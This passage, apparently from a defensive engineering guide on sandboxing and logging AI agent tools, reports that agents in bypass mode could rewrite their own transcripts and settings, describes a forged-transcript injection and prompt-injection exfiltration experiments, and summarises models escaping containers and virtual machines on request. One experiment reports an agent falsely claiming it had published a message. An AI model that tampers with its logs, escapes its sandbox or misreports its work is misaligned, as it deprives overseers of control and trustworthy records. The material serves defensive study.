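Agent-Warden also tracks files and processes but doesn't read messages, and it slowed test programs by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't record operations through io_uring, which the sales policy blocks, or through memory mapping, which Python needs. Tools that trace only system calls can show that the script mapped data.csv, but not which parts it then read. The supervisor's copies partly make up for this. The saved input contains everything the script could have read from data.csv, and comparing the files afterwards reveals changes however the script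 made them.

For `run_python`, the supervisor's record and the seccomp log are probably enough, because the script can't start new processes or reach the network. eBPF is much easier to justify for a coding agent that runs hundreds of different programs.

### Logs that an agent can rewrite

The record is poor evidence if the script can change it, so the supervisor should write it outside the sandbox, in a directory that the jail doesn't include. The script gets only the write ends of the output pipes, so it can't alter text that the supervisor has already read. It can still print false text, so a line such as "All rows processed" in the output proves only that the script printed it.

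Common coding agents don't separate the log from the agent in this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in containers. In some tests, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which shows what each harness permits but not how often a model would try it. In bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent rewrite its own transcript. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt because a filter rejected the form of the command, not because it protected the file.

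A false transcript can also change what an agent does next. All three programs can resume an earlier session by loading its transcript. When Li and colleagues added a forged entry in the correct format, each program presented it to the model as a user message in all eight of its runs. An attacker who can edit a saved session can therefore give the agent instructions that appear to come from its user.

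All three agents could also edit their own settings in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in a mode that automatically accepts file edits. The study didn't test whether the programs would adopt the new settings. Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions, but it stores the reviewer's verdicts in a file that the agent can write to.

These results apply to particular versions of the software and depend on the agent being able to write to the user's files. nsjail would prevent this kind of tampering if it were configured to keep the transcript and settings outside the jail. Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent.

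### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone who takes over the supervisor's machine could still edit old records. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. It uses a function H, such as SHA-256, that turns any data into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The supervisor calculates a value for each record from the record and the value before it:

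```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)

h(417) = H(h(416), record 417)
h(418) = H(h(417), record 418)     the sales call
h(419) = H(h(418), record 419)
```

If an attacker changes only record 418, the stored h(418) no longer matches it. But the formula isn't secret, so an attacker who can write to the whole log can recalculate h(418) and every later value, and the false chain will then pass every check. The new h(419) will differ from the original, so anyone who kept a copy of the original h(419) elsewhere can detect the change.

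The fingerprint depends on the exact bytes, so every program that checks the chain has to encode records identically. The same fields in a different order would give a different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system that uses JSON in a fixed form and includes a sequence number, which helps locate missing records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Without any outside copy, the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last record, because no later value depended on it. It also exposed none of the ten attempts to create a second version of the log with a different history, since each version was internally consistent. Comparing these versions with values stored elsewhere exposed all ten. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, a negligible delay for a tool that runs for a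 third of a second.

The outside copy has to be out of the attacker's reach. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that forbids changes for a set period, or a public log that accepts only additions. How often the supervisor sends a copy also matters. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar chain for robots, notes that an attacker could replace any history since the last copy without being detected immediately. It suggests sending a copy after every privileged action in high-risk settings, which for the sales tool could mean after each delivery.

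Storage that the operator controls protects against intruders but not against the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs and favors blockchains, which outsiders can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one value for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events. They consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies might dispute a record and haven't agreed on anyone to keep it.

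### What a hash chain can't show

A hash chain can prove that a record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the record was true when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. The chain passed its check in all 14 runs where aider left out the model's reply and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

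They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgments by reading the source code, and a model from another company also found none. Reading the records carefully is a poor substitute for such a check. Of three AI reviewers, the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones noticed 49% of subtle changes and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered records.

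Comparing the harness's record with a log from another source worked much better. In one set of tests, a proxy recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, while another program recorded processes and file changes. A mechanical comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The traffic log alone would not reveal a false test result if the harness wrote it in its own record and also gave it to the model. When Dai and colleagues tried this, the failing program's exit code revealed the false result in all 11 cases.

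The supervisor's record gives the sales tool this second source. A checking program can compare it with the harness's transcript by call ID to find calls that appear in only one. Zhao distinguishes integrity (nobody has changed the recorded events) from completeness (every event is in the record). To test completeness, the program needs a log from a point that every relevant action must pass through. If reports.example received 40 deliveries in a day and the supervisor recorded 39, one delivery bypassed the supervisor.

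### Secrets, retention and access

A full record can attract thieves, because it holds any customers' names in data.csv and any secret that a script prints. When Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret from the environment, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs, Claude Code's printed it in four of five, and Gemini CLI's masked it every time. Deleting the original secret doesn't remove the copy in the transcript. In the same study, text from a deleted notes file remained in the transcript.

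The best protection is to keep credentials out of the jail and record only their names, as the sample record does. Searching the output for secrets is less reliable. The detector that Sigdel and Baral tested found 87.5% of planted secrets. It looked for known patterns, which a customer's name or an encoded password doesn't match. The supervisor can also search for the exact value of every credential it holds, which catches those that leak verbatim.

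Sigdel and Baral remove secrets before writing the log, which is safe but destroys evidence. If a script printed a key, an investigator needs to know which key and where. It is better to encrypt the full output and keep a redacted copy for the model and for everyday debugging. Most developers would see only the redacted copy. To open the original, someone would have to give a reason and get another person's approval, and the supervisor would log the access.

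Removing a record breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* deletes old private content without removing the whole record. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the record, and adds an entry about the erasure to the chain. The chain still passes its check because it is calculated from fingerprints of the private content, not from the content itself. The sales tool could, for example, delete outputs after 30 days and keep the remaining fields for a year.

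This can fail in two ways. Someone could recover a short text such as "North,1200" by trying likely numbers until the fingerprint matches. Adding a random value before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. Backups and encryption keys can also undermine deletion. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, a shared key can recreate the key for each record in a batch, so deleting only the individual keys doesn't erase the records. The researchers don't claim that erasing keys satisfies European privacy law in every case.

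Some operators will have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim, so an operator could comply and still be unable to show what a script did.

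### Reading the record in time

Recording an action doesn't prevent it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests of AgentSight, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and condensed them to 37, and a second model correctly identified the attack. The trace already included the transmission, so the file had left the machine before the attack was identified.

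A log also does little good if its readers don't know what to look for. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing assistant whose team relied on cloud monitoring that the company had set up before it used agents. The testers still gained control of a container and reached stored copies of users' code. Writing and running a new program is a good reason for an alert on an ordinary web service, which rarely does it, but agents do it all day, so monitoring them requires looking for something more specific. Even a correct alert can fail, as one did at OpenAI in June when staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

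For the sales tool, it is convenient to run checks just before the supervisor sends the totals, while nothing has left the machine. The supervisor can check the output's format and use the record to confirm that the script exited normally and changed only the expected files. If any check fails, it can hold the totals and ask a person to look. The checks add a few milliseconds to each call. A nightly review of the same record would find the same problem, but by then the service might have had the wrong totals for hours.

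## Which programs are inside the sandbox

The sales configuration puts only one program in the jail, the Python interpreter that runs the model's script. A coding agent involves many more because it edits files, runs builds, commits to version control and calls tool servers. Tool servers are separate programs that offer tools to agents, usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many harnesses also run hooks, commands that start automatically at set moments, such as after each file edit. The developer has to decide which of these programs go inside the sandbox, because the sandbox doesn't limit the ones outside.

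### Three placements

| Placement | What it protects | What it doesn't protect | What usually stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool call in its own sandbox | The host, the harness and other calls | Files that several calls share | Harness, hooks, built-in file tools, tool servers, editor, version control |
| One sandbox for all tools | The host and the harness | Tools from one another | Harness, hooks, editor |
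| One sandbox around the whole agent | The host | The harness from the tools | Editor, the user's own shell and version control, supervisor |

Each `run_python` call gets a new sandbox, which is inconvenient when one step depends on another. In Claude Code on Linux, for example, each sandboxed command has its own loopback network, so a test can't directly connect to a web server that an earlier command started.

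If all tools share one sandbox, the agent can install packages, start a database and run tests against it. But a malicious package can then tamper with every later tool call, and any tool can read a credential that another tool left in a file.

Putting the whole agent in a sandbox also confines the harness's hooks, its local tool servers and the harness itself, which processes untrusted text. The tools then share a sandbox with the harness's settings and transcript, which agents have been able to rewrite. The sandbox also can't block the network completely, because the agent has to contact its model. A developer can also run each command in a second sandbox inside the first. If the outer sandbox is an unprivileged container, however, bubblewrap can create the inner one only in a special mode that Anthropic warns "considerably weakens security".

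Tool servers are easy to overlook. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends the size of the file's contents to a metrics service. A sandbox around shell commands wouldn't affect this tool. A sandbox around the tool server could stop it from sending the size, but a single policy would be too coarse for a server that handles several users' requests at once. If the server runs on another company's machine, the developer can control only what the agent sends to it.

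### What current products do

According to their documentation, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use bubblewrap on Linux, not nsjail. NVIDIA's OpenShell has its own supervisor, which applies Landlock and seccomp.

| Product | What is inside | On by default? | Default network access | Default write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | No | None until someone approves a host | Working directory and a temporary directory |
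| Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | Any program the user starts through it, including all of Claude Code | Separate package | None | A few runtime directories |
| Codex on the user's machine | Commands the model generates | Yes | None | Workspace and temporary directories |
| OpenShell | The whole agent | Yes, for agents started through it | Only listed hosts | `/sandbox` and `/tmp` |

Claude Code's file tools follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's rules. A sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, whereas a script under nsjail can read only what the configuration mounts.

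Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work. It recommends a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime, which puts the file tools, hooks and tool servers inside the boundary. Under sandbox-runtime, which is a beta research preview, Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration directories, so the user has to separately block writes to the files that could start unsandboxed programs in a later session.

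Codex controls calls to apps and tool servers partly through approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a destructive call always needs approval if the tool's own description labels it destructive. Adam and colleagues point out that this description may be wrong. Codex's cloud version has a setup phase with network access and secrets, followed by an agent phase that is offline by default and has no access to those secrets.

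In OpenShell, a supervisor inside each sandbox starts the agent as a restricted child process. According to NVIDIA, a gateway outside the sandbox holds the policies and credentials, and Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine provides the outer layer. Network rules specify programs as well as destinations, so a rule can let GitHub's command-line program contact GitHub while blocking other programs. A proxy records a fingerprint of each program when the program first connects, and refuses the connection if the program later changes. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy fully covers Claude Code but doesn't cover Codex, which can't contact its model until the user writes a policy for it.

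The products also respond differently when protection is unavailable. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one, unless the user sets `failIfUnavailable`. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell runs the agent without Landlock's file restrictions and logs a serious warning. Where a gap in file protection is unacceptable, NVIDIA recommends the `hard_requirement` setting, which stops the launch. sandbox-runtime fails closed if its settings file is invalid. If the default file is missing, it starts with no network access and very few writable directories, so it can start successfully without loading the user's settings.

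### How users and agents get wider access

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user approves or rejects the request, and in auto mode a second model does. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a user who once allowed `curl` may have allowed it outside the sandbox too. The setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` turns off these retries.

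Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against listing an interpreter or a script in the working directory, because Claude could write the file and then run it with the user's full access. If a command needs only one more directory or host, adding that to the sandbox's permissions is safer.

Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network. Users can send these requests to a reviewing model, which examines only actions that already need approval. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Another option, which OpenAI does not recommend, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes for its own use of Codex, and it requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

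OpenShell can let the agent draft its own network rule, although this feature is off by default. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the process:

1. The proxy refuses a request and, if it can inspect the request, tells the agent which rule is missing.
2. The agent proposes a rule, such as permission to update files in one documentation folder on GitHub.
3. A developer outside the sandbox approves it or rejects it with a reason.
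4. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the rule and the agent can retry.

The agent also explains why it wants the access, but the developer is approving the rule. The developer should judge the rule first, since a prompt injection could supply a convincing explanation for a dangerous rule. Approval can't change file rules, because OpenShell fixes them when it creates the sandbox.

### Files that trusted programs run later

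An agent can cause harm outside the sandbox without breaking through it. If the agent writes a file that a trusted program outside later runs, its commands run with that program's access. Editors, version-control programs and command shells all run commands from files in known places. In July 2026, the firm Pillar Security published research on coding agents that stayed inside their sandboxes but wrote files that trusted programs later ran (Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*).

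The products therefore make some files read-only, even in writable directories. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration. Users can't exempt one of these paths without turning off file protection altogether. Codex protects `.git`, but it protects `.agents` and `.codex` only if they already exist as directories.

These lists can miss files that appear during a session. On Linux, sandbox-runtime builds its list at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository the agent creates or downloads afterwards. On macOS, sandbox-runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers those repositories too. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything the session created.

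No list can cover the project's own source code, because the agent's job is to change it. If the agent adds harmful code to a test and the developer runs that test outside the sandbox, the code runs with the developer's full access. The safest approach is to run tests in the sandbox too and review the changes before running them anywhere else. OpenAI recommends giving the agent a separate Git branch and reviewing its work like any other proposed change.

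The sales tool has a small version of this problem. The `-I` flag protects scripts in the jail from a stray `csv.py` in `/work`, but if an analyst later runs an ordinary Python script in `/work`, that script could still import the file. The supervisor can avoid this by copying out only the expected results and discarding everything else.

### NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents, based on attacks they have seen in practice:

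- Block network access except to known destinations. An attacker who takes over the agent could otherwise steal keys and source code or control the machine remotely. NVIDIA recommends narrow allowlists, trusted DNS resolvers and company-wide blocks that users can't override.
- Block writes outside the workspace. Some files there, such as shell start-up files, run automatically. Others contain web addresses that an attacker could change to redirect data. An attacker could also plant a fake `python` program for the user to run later.
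- Block writes to configuration files everywhere, including in the workspace. Hooks and tool-server settings can start programs outside the sandbox, and files of instructions for the agent can influence later sessions. A harmful hook saved in a shared repository could affect everyone who copies it. Only the user should change these files, by editing them directly, and the agent shouldn't even be able to ask for approval.

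NVIDIA also recommends six further controls:

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | The agent can't explore the machine or find unrelated secrets |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible | Hooks, tool servers and start-up scripts don't get the user's full access |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization | An attack on the sandbox's kernel doesn't directly reach the host's kernel |
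| Ask for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules | One approval doesn't authorize later actions |
| Supply secrets only where a task needs them | The agent can't reveal a secret it doesn't have |
| Regularly clean or replace the sandbox | Old code, company data and secrets don't accumulate |

NVIDIA suggests combining these rules in four tiers. A company-wide list blocks access to critical files, even if the user approves it. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions allow necessary operations, such as reading one SSH key. Anything else needs the user's approval each time.

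The guidance includes no measurements of how much each control helps. Its recommendation on repeated approvals is the most debatable, because users readily approve frequent prompts. NVIDIA's own OpenShell keeps an approved destination open until someone recreates the sandbox, and Claude Code's basic "Yes" to a new host lasts for the session. Both reduce prompts but let later commands use an approval the user gave for something else. When the task is predictable, a narrow rule written in advance avoids both the frequent prompts and the reuse of approvals.

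### Two harmless tools

Two tools can cause harm together even if each works correctly. For example, a user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the whole repository to GitHub. The configuration file contains a private API key, so the upload reveals it. Adam and colleagues observed this sequence with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, but don't report how often it happens.

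Neither the copy nor the upload looks suspicious by itself. Blocking reads outside the workspace would prevent the leak only if the other project were outside it. Blocking the network would also prevent the leak, but it would stop the upload the user asked for. Adam and colleagues argue that users would soon disable such a restriction.

One proposal is to give each operation in a tool its own small sandbox, with a policy that depends on the current request. A program first analyzes the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. The agent's software blocks any call whose effects the policy forbids. For permitted calls, it sends specific limits, such as which directory the tool can write to. The analysis also checks that the tool's developer put sandboxes around every risky operation and passed on the limits correctly.

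In a preliminary test on one real tool server, the analysis correctly checked the sandboxes and found effects that were not sandboxed. But the design takes the policy as given, so preventing the GitHub leak still requires something to detect that the repository now contains a key. Searching the files for secrets just before the upload would be a useful but imperfect check.

### "Where Agent Defenses Fail"

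*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested how several defenses work together when an agent needs to send data out. The agent used one open-weight model and five tools. Some of its legitimate tasks included sending a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, something the agent read, such as a project's README file, contained instructions to cause harm, for example by adding a secret to the report.

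The main experiments combined three components:

- A guard checked each proposed call before the harness ran it. For web requests, it checked the destination but not the content.
- A sandbox blocked the network and made protected files read-only while the tools ran.
- A mediator outside the sandbox sent the web requests that the guard had approved.

For each run, an independent observer started two local web servers, one approved and one not, and created a new fake secret. After the run, it searched the messages the servers had received and compared the files with their original versions. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either server, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if the agent added or changed a protected file. This method detects harm from permitted calls, which a count of blocked calls would miss.

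The pilot had 110 runs and the larger experiment had 300. The table gives harmful attack runs and successful runs without an attack.

| Defenses | Harm, pilot | Success, pilot | Harm, larger test | Success, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
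| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm the observer could detect, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator restored the uploads but also let secrets out, because the mediator had permission to contact the approved service and didn't check what it was sending. The sandbox itself worked as intended in these runs.

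The content check blocked any request that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. It failed in both runs of one task, where the agent sent the secret's value without the label that came before it in the file. In a further 72 runs, it also missed encoded secrets. The observer's own check missed three encoded leaks in those runs, and the researchers found them only by decoding the messages later.

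The 72 runs also tested a stricter rule that blocked web requests and shell commands after the agent read a sensitive file. None of the six attack runs under this rule caused harm, but in the runs without an attack, the rule blocked all ten requests and commands the agent attempted after such a read. A rule like this would probably stop the GitHub leak, but it would also stop a developer's agent from publishing harmless work after reading a configuration file.

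Singh and Srinivasa then tested OpenShell with SafeAgents, a guard that scans proposed calls and uses a language model to judge some of them. The judge was the same model that ran the agent. Without either defense, 10 of 12 attack runs caused harm. With OpenShell alone, none did, but both legitimate uploads failed. Adding SafeAgents and the researchers' mediator restored the uploads, but the mediator also delivered an encoded secret in both runs of one attack. Twelve of the 80 runs gave no usable result. In those runs, the judge apparently reached its 256-token output limit, and SafeAgents blocked the call. When the researchers repeated the judge's 18 decisions with a 2,048-token limit, it returned a verdict every time.

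Restricting what the agent could send worked better. The rule allowed the mediator to send only a fixed public message. At first, it stopped both attacks and both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter "n". In all four cases, the agent then falsely reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that accepted different ways of writing a line break allowed both legitimate uploads and still stopped both attacks.

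These experiments were small, with one model, two repeats of each task, and handwritten attacks that didn't adapt to the defenses. Some attacks failed even without a defense, so their failure against a sandbox isn't evidence that the sandbox works. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that zero harmful runs out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on these tasks. The main experiments also couldn't detect every encoded secret, or file changes that the agent reversed before the run ended. The results are a poor estimate of how often real agents leak data, but even one leak to an approved service proves that checking the destination isn't enough.

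The sales tool's sending code is a mediator too, since it runs outside the jail and can contact `reports.example`. Its format check on the totals therefore matters as much as its fixed destination. The sending code should build a new message from the values it accepts instead of forwarding the script's text, so that a script can't attach an environment file to the totals. The harness should report delivery only when the service confirms it, regardless of the model's or script's output.

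## What a shared kernel leaves exposed

The Python script in the jail, the supervisor outside it and everything else on the machine share one Linux kernel. nsjail, seccomp and Landlock all depend on that kernel to enforce their rules, so a serious kernel flaw can let the script past all of them. A developer can reduce the kernel code the script can reach, or run the script on a separate kernel.

### How one flaw can remove every limit

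The kernel stores each process's restrictions in kernel memory. For the sales script, these include its process identity, mounts, seccomp filter and its group's 512 MB memory limit. The script can't change them because the processor keeps ordinary programs out of kernel memory. But the kernel is a very large program, written mostly in C, and a mistake in one function may let a caller write to the wrong place. An attacker who can do that can rewrite the restrictions. Adding more limits of the same kind helps little because the kernel stores them in the same memory.

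Containers have this weakness too. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs agents in virtual machines because "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them."

Controls on other machines keep working after such an attack. Someone who took over the host could steal the token for reports.example from the supervisor's memory, but the service would accept it only for submitting totals, and only until it expired. A firewall on separate hardware would still limit the host's connections, and copies of the hash chain stored elsewhere would still expose changes to old records.

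Security features in the kernel can also contain flaws. In 2026, the security company Qualys found nine in AppArmor, a Linux module that restricts what chosen programs can do. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*, an attacker with only ordinary local access can exploit them, and the possible effects include removing security controls and gaining root.

### Putting flawed code out of reach

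An attacker can exploit a kernel flaw only by making the kernel run the flawed code. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes a flaw whose exploitation requires two system calls, socket and setsockopt. The sales policy blocks socket, so the script would get a permission error and never reach the flaw, even on an unpatched kernel.

Filters vary widely in how much of the kernel they leave reachable. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts 361 system calls that Docker's default filter allowed outright as of May 2026, or 426 including those that depend on the container's privileges, the kernel version or the processor. The sales policy allows 46. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because Docker's list includes calls that exist only on certain processors. The number of calls is also a rough measure of risk, since ioctl leads to a great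 deal of kernel code and getpid to almost none.

Rossi and colleagues note that newly added kernel functions are more likely to contain vulnerabilities, which strengthens the case for an allowlist.

Some kernel flaws are in calls that programs need. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* describes a kernel developer's change to memory checks that left out waitid, a call that programs use to wait for processes they have started. The omission let ordinary programs overwrite kernel memory. The sales policy doesn't allow waitid because the script can't start other processes, but a coding agent that runs builds would probably need it. The same guide describes a flaw in how the kernel tracks the locations of a program's memory. A program could trigger it with ordinary memory and thread operations, which even the sales policy allows. Fixing a flaw like that requires a kernel update, which usually takes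 effect only after a restart.

### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces let nsjail run without root, but they also let an ordinary user's process run kernel code that was once available only to root, such as the code for configuring networks and mounts.

Critics consider this a bad trade. A March 2025 Qualys advisory, published by Openwall (2025), opens with a slide from grsecurity, a project that hardens the Linux kernel. According to the slide, the feature, added to Linux in February 2013, "greatly increased kernel attack surface", exposing many interfaces that had received little security scrutiny.

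The case for the feature is that the usual alternative is a launcher that runs as root, like Firejail, with the risk that brings.

As a compromise, Ubuntu uses AppArmor to deny user namespaces to ordinary programs unless a program's profile allows them. This broke enough software that a Launchpad bug report, *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, lists the programs that need profiles.

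Sandbox launchers are the hardest case. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, on the change for Ubuntu 24.04, explains that the developers planned no exemption for bubblewrap because it can start any program in a new user namespace, so a malicious program could use bubblewrap to get around the restriction. The same objection applies to nsjail. On a server, an administrator could write a profile for nsjail and allow only the supervisor's account to run nsjail.

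Qualys's advisory described three ways around Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces. Ubuntu's developers reply in *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* that it still protects many applications. They recommend extra settings against two of the bypasses and plan to turn those settings on by default in later releases.

The sales script itself gains little from user namespaces, because nsjail drops the administrative powers before Python starts and the filter blocks requests for another user namespace. The added risk comes mainly from other programs on the host, which can also create user namespaces if the administrator enables them for everyone. Sandlock largely avoids the dispute, because Wang and Zheng designed it to need neither root nor namespaces prepared in advance.

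### Escapes without a kernel flaw

A configuration error can defeat isolation even if the kernel works correctly. Common examples are a container with full administrative privileges, a writable mount of a host directory, and access to the socket that controls Docker. In each case, the contained program can reach the host with permissions it already has.

Virtual machines can have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers combined a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel with a writable share of the entire host disk to let Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent read and write files across a Mac. According to the article, Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, although the latest version runs in the cloud by default. Copying the files a task needs into the virtual machine and copying the results out is safer than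 sharing the host disk.

Programs that share a kernel also compete for its resources, and cgroups don't count everything they use. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes a study in which containers got around the kernel's accounting by moving work out of their own groups. They exceeded their limits by up to 200 times and reduced the performance of other containers by 95%. nsjail's time limit would end such a run, but it could slow other users' programs until then.

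Shared hardware can also leak information through side channels. Two programs on one processor may share a cache, and one of them can sometimes infer the other's secrets by timing its own memory accesses. A system-call filter can't block this, because reading memory and measuring time don't require system calls. Separate kernels don't remove the risk either, because the programs can still share hardware. The usual precautions are to keep the processor's and kernel's protections turned on and to run different customers' code on different cores or machines.

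### Models against containers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. The model gets a command shell in a container and must read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

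In the first results, from March 2026, the best models reliably exploited common configuration errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts on medium-difficulty tasks. No model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about $1.

Those results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It was allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so the improvement reflects more computation as well as a better model. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox stopped responding, typically after the model's own exploit had crashed it. Such a crash would probably attract attention on a monitored system.

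The benchmark doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would escape, because Marchand and colleagues told the models to break out, planted the weaknesses and used no intrusion detection. A patched, carefully configured container would have none of these known flaws, but careful configuration is difficult even for experts. During development, models found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended, two of which used default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine.

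A virtual machine doesn't guarantee containment either. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. He counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it fully worked. The model first used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. After he updated the kernel, the model used flaws that the original developers had fixed but his Linux distribution hadn't. He then built the latest version of the virtual-machine software himself, and the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working escape.

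Some of the conditions favored the model. It started on the host, where it could learn things that are harder to discover from inside the virtual machine. The host's protections against processor flaws were also turned off, and the model tried to exploit those flaws but found the method too unreliable. It worked for about 12 hours with little help, so even if these conditions saved it time, the result is strong evidence that a virtual machine alone may not hold a capable model that is trying to escape.

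### A different kernel for the tool

Three designs put more between the tool and the host than nsjail does:

| Design | What an attacker has to break to reach the host or the supervisor | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| nsjail | The host's kernel, through the calls the filter allows | Linux, with user namespaces or root |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's kernel through a short list of calls | Linux |
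| Firecracker | Usually the virtual machine's kernel, then Firecracker and its jail or the host's virtualization code | Hardware virtualization |
| Airlock | The agent's kernel, then the supervisor's virtual machine or the firmware and hardware that separate them | A new type of Arm processor |

gVisor's kernel is an ordinary program that runs in user mode. When the script calls openat, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own code instead of passing it directly to Linux. It still needs some basic services from the host. In 2020, *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* put the number of host calls it needed at fewer than 20, out of nearly 400 in Linux. gVisor's developers also wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors behind kernel flaws in C.

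*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so users would hardly notice the added delay, but a script that spends 10 seconds reading a large file could take 2 to 4 seconds longer.

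gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for each program, which is harder for some than for others. Wang and Zheng warn of problems with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, the Chrome browser, Docker and models on graphics processors inside gVisor. Docker needed special settings, and one group of services needed fixed network addresses because gVisor couldn't use Docker's usual method of finding them by name. This demonstration on gVisor's own site proves that such a system can work, but not that an arbitrary project will run unchanged.

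Firecracker starts microVMs, each with its own Linux kernel. A kernel flaw in the guest, the system inside the virtual machine, gives an attacker control of the guest but not of the host. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker is deliberately small and emulates only a few simple devices. It is also limited to about 40 system calls and runs in its own jail, so an attacker who took it over would still face a filter and namespaces like nsjail's. A flaw in KVM is worse because KVM is inside the host's kernel.

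The general argument for virtual machines, given in MITRE's *MID 015*, is that an operating system's kernel typically has a larger attack surface than the software that separates virtual machines. According to *SideKernel*, Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it too. Dinaburg's test used QEMU, which is much larger than Firecracker, so his results don't apply directly to Firecracker, though both depend on KVM.

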